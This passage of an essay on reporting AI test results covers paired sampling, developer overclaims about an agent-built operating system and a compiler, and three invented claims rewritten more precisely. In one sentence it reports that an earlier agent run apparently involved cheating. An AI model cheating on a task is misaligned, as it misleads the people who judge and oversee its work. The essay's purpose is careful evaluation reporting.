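The default system's 60% is a typical-use result if the questions are typical. The table also shows that the best system could answer 30 of the 40 questions the default system got wrong. Better access might fix those 30 failures, but neither system could answer the other ten that day.

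A researcher might try to save money by giving the best system only the 40 questions that the default failed. It would get 30 right, and adding these to the default's 60 successes would suggest a score of 90%. That would overstate the best system's true score of 85%, because it fails five of the questions that the default got right.

Researchers can avoid this by testing both systems on a smaller random sample of questions. If the best system costs $2 a question, testing it on all 1,000 questions in a study would cost $2,000, but testing it on a random 100 would cost $200. With a sample of 100, the 25-point difference in the table would be uncertain by about ten points either way, which is precise enough to show that the choice of product matters. Researchers who can't afford even that can report what they tested and say that they did not compare it with the best system.

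### The same rules for developers

AI companies advertise their products with selected successes, so critics have reason to resent advice on careful wording. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt, for about $900. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long. Google did not say how many attempts it took to write that prompt. An earlier run had apparently involved cheating, after which Google added safeguards and started again.

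Google also did not publish the prompt, the code or the record of the agents' work, so nobody outside the company could check whether the agents had copied an existing system. Simple operating systems are a common student project, and many examples are online. Rabanser and colleagues do credit Google with reporting the exact cost, $916.92, which many developers leave out.

They still conclude that the demonstration adds to the evidence that agents can work for long periods without getting stuck. A reader objected that this doesn't follow, because Google had not released enough information to show whether the agents got stuck. The objection is fair if the demonstration is the only evidence, but it can add a little to several better-documented examples.

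Vague descriptions also cause avoidable arguments. Anthropic's compiler could compile Linux, a large, complicated operating system. But users complained that, unless they changed its setup, it failed on "hello world", traditionally the first program a beginner writes. Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply about the project because Anthropic had not said clearly what it was measuring. The project was impressive evidence that agents could keep working on a well-defined task, but it did little to show that they could produce software ready for other people to use.

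Developers should therefore report the model, settings, date, cost, number of attempts and any human help, just as critics should. They should also say whether they chose the task after seeing which ones worked. Bowman limited his rule to failures because developers try to fix failures in the next generation of models but preserve successes. Developers should still say how they achieved a success, and Bowman thought a matching rule for successes could help.

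### Three claims, rewritten

The claims and test results that follow are invented.

**"AI is useless for reading contracts."** A tenants' charity reached this conclusion after testing a chatbot. It could write instead:

> In March 2026, the free version of Chatbot A missed the break clause in 14 of 40 English tenancy agreements. The best version on sale missed it in 3. We had decided in advance not to recommend any version that missed it in more than one.

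The charity now names the product, plan and date, so a reader can tell when the result may be outdated. It says "missed the break clause" instead of "useless", because it tested one part of reading a contract and the chatbot may be good at others. The paired result shows that most of the failures came from the free version. Even the best version did not meet the threshold, so the charity's warning still stands, and the developer can see what a future version would have to achieve.

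**"Our AI does a week of bookkeeping in ten minutes."** The company that sells this product had based its advertisement on its best run. A more accurate version would be:

> In October 2026, our agent prepared monthly accounts for 20 small firms, with one attempt per firm. Six sets needed no corrections. Each run took about ten minutes, and an accountant then spent a median of two hours checking and correcting the accounts. We have not measured whether firms save time overall.

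The company now reports all 20 attempts, so customers can see that the advertised result was unusual. It also reports the accountant's time, which is far longer than the agent's. The last sentence separates what the agent did from what customers gain. To claim a saving, the company would need to compare firms that use the agent with similar firms that don't. It can still advertise the six perfect sets of accounts as a best case if it gives the other 14 results alongside them.

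**"AI doesn't work in Africa."** A development agency wrote this after testing a farming chatbot in one Nigerian state. Its evidence supports something narrower:

> In June 2026, the free version of Chatbot B gave safe and correct advice on 52 of 100 questions that maize farmers in Oyo State had asked in Yoruba. When we translated the same questions into English, it did so on 81. We did not test other languages or chatbots, or whether farmers followed the advice.

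The reworded claim covers one group of farmers in one Nigerian state instead of "Africa", because the agency has no evidence about Kenyan nurses or Egyptian programmers. The questions came from farmers, so they are better evidence of typical use than a translated exam would be. Asking them in both languages shows that the chatbot could give useful answers about maize but often didn't in Yoruba, although a poor translation could also have changed some of the questions. The agency can now look for a chatbot with better Yoruba, which it would have had no reason to do if it had believed its original claim.
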